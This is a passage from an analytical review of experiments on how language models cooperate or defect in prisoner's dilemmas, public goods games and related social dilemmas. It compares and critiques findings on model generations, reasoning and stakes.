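Affonso reports that cooperation fell across four OpenAI generations and rose across Google's. The OpenAI sequence runs from GPT-4o Mini at 50.3% to GPT-5 Nano at 1.5%, but it mixes age with size because it counts Mini and Nano models of the same generation as separate steps. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation still fell steeply, from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3%. It did not decline steadily among OpenAI's larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%.

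A model's size may therefore matter as much as its generation. The forum post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* reports that smaller models in a series defected more than larger ones, across about 10,000 games among more than 100 models. A decline in cooperation across generations of a company's smallest models is weak evidence of a decline in its best ones.

The rise in cooperation across Google's models is clearer within the Flash line. With the same mix of partners, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time, 2.5 Flash 28.5% and 3 Flash 56.8%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the study, cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7% against 56.2%). These two rates come from only 56 and 61 matches, so their 95% confidence intervals are wide, though they do not overlap.

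Affonso miscalculates in warning that a firm that replaces GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". The 33 comes from dividing GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate by that of GPT-5 Nano, a different model. GPT-4o Mini already defected in 49.7% of its decisions, so no model could defect much more than twice as often. GPT-5 Mini defected 1.9 times as often and GPT-5 Nano 2.0 times. This is still a large change for a firm that relies on cooperation, because cooperation almost disappears.

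Affonso supports the view that developers' training explains the differences by pointing out that the four larger Claude models lie within 2.5 points of one another. This explanation is a conjecture, as Affonso partly concedes, because the study tests finished models and doesn't vary their training. OpenAI's eight models span 52 points, more than the gap between any two developers' averages, so the developer's name alone predicts little about an OpenAI model. A proper test would compare versions of one model that differ only in this training.

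### Profiles of conditional cooperation

Affonso sorts the models by how they reply to a partner's last move. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated (%) | Cooperates after partner defected (%) | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | grudge-holder |
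| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | grudge-holder |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 | unconditional defector |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | anti-reciprocator |

A tit-for-tat player would cooperate 100% of the time after its partner cooperates and 0% of the time after its partner defects. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this pattern. GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its partner did. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated, which would reward a partner for defecting.

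The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is weak. A model counts as a grudge-holder if it cooperates after fewer than 3% of defections, and by that rule GPT-4.1 should be one too. The counts are also small. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181, so three decisions separate the two labels.

Affonso likens the grudge-holders to grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the partner first defects and then defects for the rest of the game. But tit-for-tat also never cooperates right after a partner's defection. The two strategies differ only when a partner defects and then cooperates again, because tit-for-tat then resumes cooperating and grim trigger does not. Grim trigger would therefore have a lower score after the partner's cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro does score lower there than Claude Opus 4.6, but it also defects in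 every last round, which is one of its nine replies in each match. A model that did this could score at most 89%, even if it copied its partner in every other round.

### Asking for the whole strategy

To tell such strategies apart, an experimenter needs to know the model's own last move as well as its partner's. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described a previous round of a prisoner's dilemma to each model and asked for its next move. They asked 50 times for each of the round's four possible outcomes, and another 50 times for a first-round move. The payoffs were 3, 0, 5 and 1, and the prompt described the game as lasting "several rounds".

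The table compares the models' cooperation rates, in percent, with those of four strategies from the theoretical literature. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action if that action earned one of the two higher payoffs, and otherwise switches. Forgiver defects only after a round in which it cooperated and its partner did not.

| Player | First round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
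|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tit-for-tat* | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| *Grim trigger* | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Win-stay, lose-shift* | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| *Forgiver* | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 |

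All five models keep cooperating once both players have started to, and four of them always defect after a partner exploits them. The models differ in whether they can return to cooperation afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 plays exactly like Forgiver, GPT-4o plays exactly like grim trigger, and none of the five plays tit-for-tat.

Against a player who always defects, Forgiver cooperates in every other round, so the defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. If the game might end after any round, always defecting earns more on average than cooperating, because the 5 comes first. With a one-in-two chance of stopping after each round, the expected totals are 7.3 points for defecting and 6 for cooperating. Claude Sonnet 4 still played Forgiver when the prompt gave that stopping probability.

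This weakness did it little harm against the other four models. In 15 tournaments among strategies the models produced under different conditions, Claude Sonnet 4's came first 12 times. In the tournament based on the table above, four of the five strategies never defect first, so all the differences in score come from Gemini 2.5 Pro's occasional opening defections. Forgiver recovers from those, while grim trigger does not. A different strategy could win in a population with more exploitative players. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) tested language models in a more varied field of 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these and sometimes better, and they adjusted within a few rounds when a partner changed its strategy mid-game.

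Some of the profiles clash with Affonso's. Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated after mutual cooperation in Pal and colleagues' test, but Affonso found that it cooperated after only 14.3% of its partners' cooperative moves. Affonso pooled ten games, told the model when play would end and used a setting that makes answers more random. Pal and colleagues called cooperation "L" and listed it first every time, so a preference for that letter or position would have looked like cooperation. Such a preference cannot fully explain their result, because the model's answers also depended on the previous round. Still, Llama's odd profile in Affonso's data may come partly from the test and should not count as a fixed trait.

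The Claude models also differ from each other. Forgiver would cooperate half the time with a partner who always defects, but the larger Claude models in Affonso's study cooperated after fewer than 9% of defections. Those models are newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and saw the full history of play. The history probably matters, because Claude Sonnet 4 became less forgiving when Pal and colleagues showed it two past rounds instead of one. It then defected even after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that.

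Adding one sentence to the prompt changed most models' profiles. The original prompt already told the models that their reward was their total points. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defected in nearly every situation, while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B still opened by cooperating and continued to cooperate. The added sentence does not change the payoffs, so the first three models must have responded to it as a cue about how to play.

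### Forgiveness in older models

The earliest studies reached different conclusions about whether models forgive a defection. In tests by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. Even when the prompt explained that the partner would defect once and then always cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, so its refusal did not come from misreading the partner. It did cooperate throughout with a partner that never defected.

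GPT-4 scored more in that experiment by refusing to forgive its partner. It scored nothing in the round when the partner defected and 10 points in each of the nine remaining rounds, for a total of 90. It would have scored 72 if it had forgiven immediately. The partner was scripted to keep cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 could exploit it without penalty. The same behaviour would have lowered GPT-4's score against a partner able to retaliate.

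*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found the opposite in other models. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round games against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. When partners defected less than 30% of the time, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated and were more forgiving than people usually are. Llama 3 exploited any partner that did not always cooperate.

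Forgiving a random partner, though, brings no benefit. Its next move does not depend on what the model does, so defecting earns more in every round. The models' instructions were to get the highest possible total in the long run, so the two forgiving models either were willing to give up points or did not realise they were losing them. Some of the forgiveness looks like confusion. When Llama 2 could see the full history of a game against a partner that always defected, it began to cooperate again halfway through. Fontana and colleagues therefore tested how many past rounds to include in the prompt.

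These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and the studies used different models, partners and game lengths.

### The last round

Affonso's models behaved very differently from one another when they reached the announced last round.

| Model | Round 1 (%) | Round 9 (%) | Round 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
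| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about equally often in round nine. In round ten, Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating at about the same rate, while Gemini 3 Pro defected in all 61 of its matches. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperates after a defection, and many of its scripted partners were defecting by then, so its 57% cooperation rate does not mean that it turned on four partners in ten at the end. GPT-4.1 also defected in the last round, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so to a lesser extent.

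Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning changed along with its moves. It often mentioned trust and reputation through round nine, then shifted to strategy and defection in round ten. An agent like this would look cooperative in any test that stopped before the last round.

In a standard ten-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting only in the last round changes each principal's total by only a few points, while mutual defection from the start loses both of them most of what they could have earned. Two agents that cooperate throughout earn 30 points each. If one defects in the last round, it earns 32 and the other earns 27. If both defect in the last round, they earn 28 each, and if both always defect, they earn 10 each. Last-round defection would matter more if the last round were worth much more than the others, as when a buyer places one final large order.

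Pal and colleagues had their five models play each other and themselves, and told them in the prompt that each game would last exactly ten rounds. In every game, GPT-5 cooperated for the first nine rounds and defected in the last. The other four models cooperated to the end, either because their choices depended on something besides points or because they did not work out that defecting would earn more points. The next section examines whether longer reasoning leads models to such defections.

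The models also responded differently to not knowing when the game would end. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round cooperation fell from 98% to 20% as the stated chance of stopping after each round rose from 1% to 50%. GPT-5 still opened with cooperation but became less likely to resume cooperating after it had defected. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B hardly reacted. In Akata and colleagues' earlier tests, GPT-4 defected in every round whenever the prompt mentioned any chance of stopping, but GPT-4o did not.

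### People playing GPT-5.2

Pairing a model with scripted partners or other models can show how it replies, but not how people would treat it. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money at two British universities. Most knowingly played against GPT-5.2, and the rest played against another participant.

Each person played seven games. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so games lasted five rounds on average. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points, and mutual defection earned each 17. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 37, and the cooperator got nothing. The researchers picked one game at random and paid 8 pence per point earned in it. GPT-5.2 started every game with no memory of earlier ones.

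Of the four groups, one played GPT-5.2 without talking to it, one chatted with it before the first round of each game, and one chatted with it before every round. The fourth chatted with a human partner before every round.

| | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, chat before each game | GPT-5.2, chat before every round | Person, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
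| Participants' cooperation rate (%) | 48.9 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 76.3 |
| Rounds in which both cooperated (%) | 45.3 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 69.0 |
| Participants' most common estimated strategy | always defect (40%) and grim trigger (40%) | grim trigger (56%) | always cooperate (40%) | tit-for-tat (40%) |

One conversation before the game raised people's cooperation with GPT-5.2 by 35 points, and further conversations added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos copied the design of an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people played each other and chatting before every round added another 11 points. The results probably differ because GPT-5.2 gave people little to renegotiate. It opened with cooperation in at least about 90% of games in every group, and it rarely defected first. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person defected first in nearly all of those games.

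GPT-5.2's moves fit tit-for-tat best in all three groups. Without chat, tit-for-tat's estimated share was 90%. After a person defected, GPT-5.2 punished for longer than people did, often until the end of the game. This could still be tit-for-tat rather than a permanent refusal to cooperate, because the games were short and tit-for-tat keeps defecting for as long as its partner does.

People who always defected against GPT-5.2 made less money than they would have by cooperating. Against tit-for-tat in this game, always cooperating earns an expected 150 points, compared with 105 for always defecting. In the group without chat, 40% seem to have defected throughout, probably because they did not expect the machine to cooperate. Much of what looks like selfishness in such a game can be distrust, and a short conversation removed most of that distrust.

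Whether people cooperate more with GPT-5.2 than with each other is less certain. The 8-point gap was borderline statistically significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. In addition, the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 were in Lancaster, while the human pairs and the group without chat were in Birmingham. A difference between the two student populations could explain the 8-point gap, though it is unlikely to explain the 35-point effect of chat.

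The estimated strategies also call for caution, because always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger look the same until somebody defects. When people chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection, so many of the people classed as cooperating unconditionally may never have had a reason to retaliate.

Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players wrote with what they did next. They conclude that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. In the group that chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, the researchers could check 108 threats against a later move, but only 1.6% of people's 849 sets of messages, or about 14, contained threats. The rest must have come from GPT-5.2, so the unfulfilled threats were probably mostly the model's. If so, when an agent that plays close to tit-for-tat can talk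 to its partner after a defection, it becomes more lenient than its threats imply.

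## Whether step-by-step reasoning makes models more selfish

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In 2025 two research teams reported that reasoning models cooperate much less than models that answer straight away. Both warned that improving agents' reasoning could make them worse for the groups they act in. Later experiments support only part of that claim.

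### Thinking before giving

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) starts from a finding by Rand and others that people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to give than people who took their time. Rand's team concluded that people have an impulse to give, which reflection can suppress, though other researchers dispute this.

Li and Shirado looked for the same pattern in a language model by having GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, play one round of a public goods game. Four players each give their whole endowment or keep it, and the experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally. Each point given returns only half a point to the giver, so a player earns more by keeping everything, whatever the others do. When GPT-4o answered directly, it gave in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then had it split the decision into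 steps and work through them in order. With five or six steps, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by a similar amount.

GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself from the game's instructions, and in one five-step example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". That step gives the model a selfish goal, so some of the fall in cooperation may come from that goal rather than from the extra calculation.

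Li and Shirado next compared four models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers, in 100 single-round trials of each game. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money with another player, who has no say. In each pair of percentages in the table, the first is for the model without reasoning and the second is for its reasoning counterpart.

| Models compared | Share given away in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
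|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell in every row, but by very different amounts. The largest drops are between separate models, such as GPT-4o and o1, whose training may differ in other ways. Only the Claude row compares the same model with reasoning on and off, and its cooperation in the two dilemmas fell by just 4 and 6 points. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning.

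The team also measured how often models give up points to punish selfish behaviour. GPT-4o punished a player who had treated a third person selfishly in 98% of trials, and o1 did so in 59%. When the model was the victim, the rates were 13% for GPT-4o and 4% for o1. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart. In a single-round game, a player who punishes loses points and gets no later benefit, so an agent that only maximised its own points would never do it.

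DeepSeek-R1 does not fit this pattern. It never cooperated in either dilemma, yet it punished on behalf of a third person every time. In the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, its minimum acceptable offer averaged 21.9% of the money, compared with 10.0% for DeepSeek-V3. A purely self-interested player would accept any offer above zero.

### Mixed groups

Li and Shirado then placed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. They tried every mix, from four copies of GPT-4o to four of o1, and ran each 100 times. They told the models that "future interactions are uncertain", but not how many rounds there would be.

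Groups of four GPT-4o copies almost always cooperated, while groups of four o1 copies cooperated about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, cooperation began at 57.5% and ended below 50%. The difference between the two models shrank over the rounds, but overall cooperation declined because GPT-4o's giving fell more than o1's rose.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals probably exclude the points players receive at the start of each round. If they were included, one group could finish with at most twice as much as another, because the pool is only doubled. Based on the cooperation rates, the GPT-4o groups would then have finished with about two-thirds more than the o1 groups.

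### A game with rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents a way to enforce cooperation, adapting an experiment that Gürerk and others ran with people in 2006. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Each agent joins one of two groups. One group allows rewards and punishments (the sanctioning group) and the other does not.
2. The members of each group play the public goods game described earlier among themselves, with 20 tokens each.
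3. Agents in the sanctioning group can spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. A token spent on a reward gives the other agent 1 token, and a token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens away.

Suppose all seven agents join the sanctioning group and six of them contribute everything. The seventh gains 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. If each of the other six spends one token to punish it, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and would have done better to contribute. But each punisher would be better off keeping its token and leaving the punishment to the others. The program also changes the agents' labels every round, so an agent can't build a reputation for punishing.

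The table gives averages over five runs, except for the two models marked with an asterisk, which the team could afford to run only once.

| Player | Contribution (of 20) | Free-riders (%) | In the sanctioning group (%) | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 | 99.6 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 | 58.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 98.5 | 0.05 | 45.7 |
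| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 97.5 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort* | 12.6 | 29.5 | 70.5 | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 100 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2 | 42.9 | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview* | 9.2 | 51.4 | 47.6 | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3 | 28.0 | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| *People* | 18.3 | near 0 at the end | 92.9 at the end | 1.66 | – |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that all four models without built-in reasoning contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Over the 15 rounds, groups of these non-reasoning models reached and kept high contributions. The o1-mini agents left the sanctioning group and ended up contributing nothing. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. Contributions by o1-preview and by o3-mini at high effort fluctuated. When the researchers changed the game's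 parameters and rewrote the prompt as a story, Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini behaved much as before.

The results for o3-mini complicate the claim that reasoning makes models more selfish. When this one model was run at three levels of reasoning effort, its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The agents were also more divided at high effort, with about two-thirds of contributions at 15 tokens or more and almost 30% at 5 or fewer. More reasoning therefore went with more generosity and more free-riding in the same group, although a single run at high effort is weak evidence for either.

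Payoffs, however, fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens as o3-mini's reasoning effort rose. At high effort, the agents earned less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. Without punishments, the high-effort agents' contributions would have brought each of them about 47.5 tokens a round.

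Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as the people in the 2006 experiment, and three of the four non-reasoning models joined the sanctioning group as readily as people did. But people punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore doubt that the models understand deterrence. Rewards may work well in a group made up of copies of a cooperative model but fail to stop an agent that keeps free-riding.

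### From calculation to defection

Both teams attribute the selfishness to models calculating what is best for themselves. When a model reasons through a prisoner's dilemma, it calculates that defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so it defects. If it answers immediately, it may not make this calculation and may simply give the answer that sounds most decent.

An agent could do the same arithmetic and still cooperate if it gave enough weight to the group's total. So when the prompt states no goal and a reasoning model defects, the selfish goal came from the model. GPT-4o's reasoning, for example, included an instruction to ensure self-interest.

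The agents' written reasons in the sanctioning game broadly fit this account. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to categorize them. Agents in groups that built up cooperation gave cooperative arguments 63.4 percentage points more often than those in groups where cooperation collapsed. In the collapsing groups, appeals to the Nash equilibrium were 32.3 points more common and arguments for free-riding 28.2 points more common. All the collapsing groups consisted of o1-mini agents, so these figures compare one model with four others and cannot show that reasoning in general produces such arguments.

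In the group without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for that round. Llama-3.3-70B contributed all its tokens, saying this would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". A token put into the pool returns less than a token to the giver, so this is false unless other agents reward the contribution. Llama added that others might reward it, so its choice may have been sound. It may also have cooperated partly because it misjudged how contributing affects its own payoff.

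### Watching a decision form

A model's written reasoning can leave out what drives its choices, so *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines the internal representations of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The model played 250 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds each against scripted partners, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The prompt included a 70% chance of another round and an instruction to choose the action that best served the model's long-run interest.

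The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of partner it faced and one about its next move. They used the probabilities of the possible answers to track how both judgements changed during the reasoning. The table shows how likely the model was to defect before it started reasoning and after it finished.

| Partner | Before reasoning (%) | After reasoning (%) | Best reply |
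|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 27 | 83 | defect |
| Always defects | 34 | 94 | defect |
| Chooses at random | 32 | 87 | defect |
| Tit-for-tat | 29 | 65 | cooperate |

Reasoning more than doubled the chance of defection against each of the four partners. This served the goal in the prompt against the first three, but not against tit-for-tat, where cooperating throughout earns an expected 10 points and defecting throughout only 7.3. The "before" column may not show how an ordinary model would choose, because answering before any reasoning is unnatural for a model trained to reason first.

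The mistake against tit-for-tat began when the model misjudged its partner. After both players had defected for several rounds, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects. In 94.6% of the rounds where its final identification was wrong, it had identified the partner correctly earlier in its reasoning and then reasoned its way to the wrong answer. It also tended to defect when it could not identify the partner. It usually settled on a judgement about the partner before choosing a move, which fits the idea that the judgement shapes the move.

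The researchers also estimated which words the model's internal activity was making more likely at each point. In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" came up internally 605 tokens before it appeared in the text. In 73.9% of rounds, words about exploitation ranked high internally but never appeared in the written reasoning. Counting the arguments a model writes down, as was done for the sanctioning game, can therefore miss concerns that affect its choice.

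### Defection without a reasoning model

Many models defect even without step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that reasoning is not the main cause of defection. When Tewolde and colleagues gave recent models selfish goals in single-round dilemmas, all the models defected, with or without reasoning. Pal and colleagues got much the same result with GPT-4o when they added a sentence telling it to maximise its own points.

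Backmann and colleagues asked every model to think step by step, and in their neutral games GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini had the same cooperation rate, 20.1%. This suggests that much of the gap between ordinary and reasoning models can disappear when both write out their thoughts, although the figures are not directly comparable with Li and Shirado's because the games and partners differed. In some model families, the larger models cooperate more than the smaller ones, so greater capability does not always reduce cooperation.

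Affonso tested two models with thinking switched off and on. Thinking lowered cooperation by 0.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. It did raise both models' scores in games that test strategic reasoning, so the extra thinking had some effect. Even with thinking off, the models usually wrote a short explanation with their choice, so the test compares less reasoning with more.

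In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, the opposite of what Li and Shirado found. The difference came from how R1 responded to defection. After a partner defected, R1 cooperated 22.8% of the time, compared with 8.8% for V3. After a partner cooperated, R1 was slightly less cooperative than V3. R1's behavior is hard to explain as a careful attempt to earn points in a repeated game, because cooperating after a defection rewards the partner for defecting.

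### Reasoning about a long history

In other repeated games, reasoning sharply reduced cooperation even though cooperating could benefit the agents. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The agents knew each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and they had instructions to aim for the highest long-run total. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and ran the games with and without written reasoning.

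In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who can share the proceeds or keep them. When Llama-3.3-70B could see 80 rounds of history, it always cooperated in this game if it gave only its decision, but cooperated 6.9% of the time if it had to reason first. The largest drops for two other models were 77.2 and 64.7 percentage points. For each model, Liu and colleagues chose the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation the most. In the other three games, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round with 80 rounds of history, even when it reasoned first.

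A dominant action cannot explain this collapse, because agents that expect about a hundred more rounds have good reason to keep cooperating. The researchers suggest that a model which writes out its reasoning spends much of it listing past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. In a separate test, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. The history was still the same length, so its content had triggered the collapse. Retaliation also lowered the agents' own rewards. As Gemma-3-12B's visible history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, its cooperation in the trust game fell from 51.2% to 9.5% and its reward from 8.59 to 5.19.

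The kind of reasoning may matter more than the amount. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not trained on. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, regardless of the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. It is therefore unclear whether the model learned to think ahead or learned that such reasoning ends in cooperation.

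### Paying in before anything comes back

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (2026) describes a game in which a group must pay into a shared project for some time before it returns anything. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers chose for its reasoning ability, drifted into free-riding and never reached the profitable stage. Groups of Llama3-8B, chosen as the more intuitive model, did reach it. Groups that mixed different agents were more likely to overcome free-riding. Commitments to specific amounts made cooperation higher and steadier, while vague slogans helped only a little.

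The researchers attribute the result to Qwen's rationality, but their comparison cannot establish this. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B come from different developers and differ in training data and tuning as well as in reasoning. Neither is a reasoning model in the sense used here. Free-riding is also not clearly the rational choice in such a game, because an agent whose contribution helps start a profitable project may gain more than it contributes.

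### Tests on newer models

The models in the two 2025 studies date from 2024 and early 2025. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three older models without reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. All played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. Generous partners rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. Extortionate partners exploited the model, cooperating just enough to keep it cooperating. The models also learned about their partner's reputation and, after each round, saw a picture of its facial expression.

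The newer models did not cooperate less than the older ones. They cooperated between 52.3% and 56.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for GPT-4o and 56.8% for Claude 3.5, the most cooperative older model. The newer models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Facial expressions changed the older models' cooperation rates by up to 11 percentage points but had no significant overall effect on the newer models.

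In the last round against a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. All three reasoned about the same payoffs, so reasoning alone does not determine whether a model exploits a partner who can no longer respond.

De Melo and colleagues also used a harmony game, where each player scores more by cooperating, whatever the other does. If reasoning had made a model averse to cooperation, it should score badly here, while a model that chooses the highest-scoring action should always cooperate. The newer models cooperated 100% of the time and the older ones about 60%. Some older models defected to match a partner's defection, even though this lowered their own score.

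These results favour a narrower claim than the 2025 papers make. In a single-round dilemma, reasoning can lead a model that cooperates by default to take the dominant action, and this change was very large for some models from 2024 and early 2025. But reasoning does not make models less cooperative in general. In repeated games, its effect depends on whether the model works out what cooperation will earn later, judges its partner correctly and stops reacting to old defections.

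Even the narrower claim rests mostly on comparisons between different models. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their newer and older models differ in training and size as well as reasoning. The newer models still did better in the harmony game when given less time to think, so part of the improvement probably comes from training. The team calls for a test that varies the amount of reasoning in a single model. Li and Shirado's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes closest for single-round dilemmas, and it found a drop of only 4 to 6 points. None of these studies repeats the sanctioning game on newer models, so it is unknown whether those models would free-ride as o1-mini did.

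## Whether models respond to the size of the stakes

An agent that weighs its own gain against the group's should act differently when either changes. If it cooperates just as much as before, something other than that comparison is probably driving its choice. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a larger version of the collective-risk game, in which players pay to prevent a shared loss. The study varied the chance of the loss from zero to certainty.

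### When preventing the loss is worth it

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, and everyone then sees what each player put in. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a single lottery wipes out everyone's savings with probability *p*. The pool pays nothing back in either case.

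An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If all six pay it, each is sure to end with 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise has nothing, for an average of (1 − *p*) × 40. The two amounts are equal when

(1 − *p*) × 40 = 20, which gives *p* = 1/2

If the group pays nothing, each player is left with an average of 36 at a risk of 0.1 and 4 at a risk of 0.9. The group therefore does best on average by paying nothing when the risk is below one half and exactly 120 when it is above.

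As in the four-player version, nobody paying is a Nash equilibrium. This holds at every risk short of certainty, because one player can add at most 40 units, too few to reach the target alone. All six players paying equal shares is an equilibrium only when the risk is at least one half. An agent that pays nothing at high risk may simply expect the others to pay too little.

Payments are easier to interpret when they cannot do any good. At zero risk, players keep their savings whether or not the pool fills up, so a payment reduces the payer's savings and helps nobody. The same is true once the pool has reached 120 or can no longer reach it. In all these cases, neither caution nor generosity is a reason to pay, whatever the player expects from the others.

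### About 20 units at almost any risk

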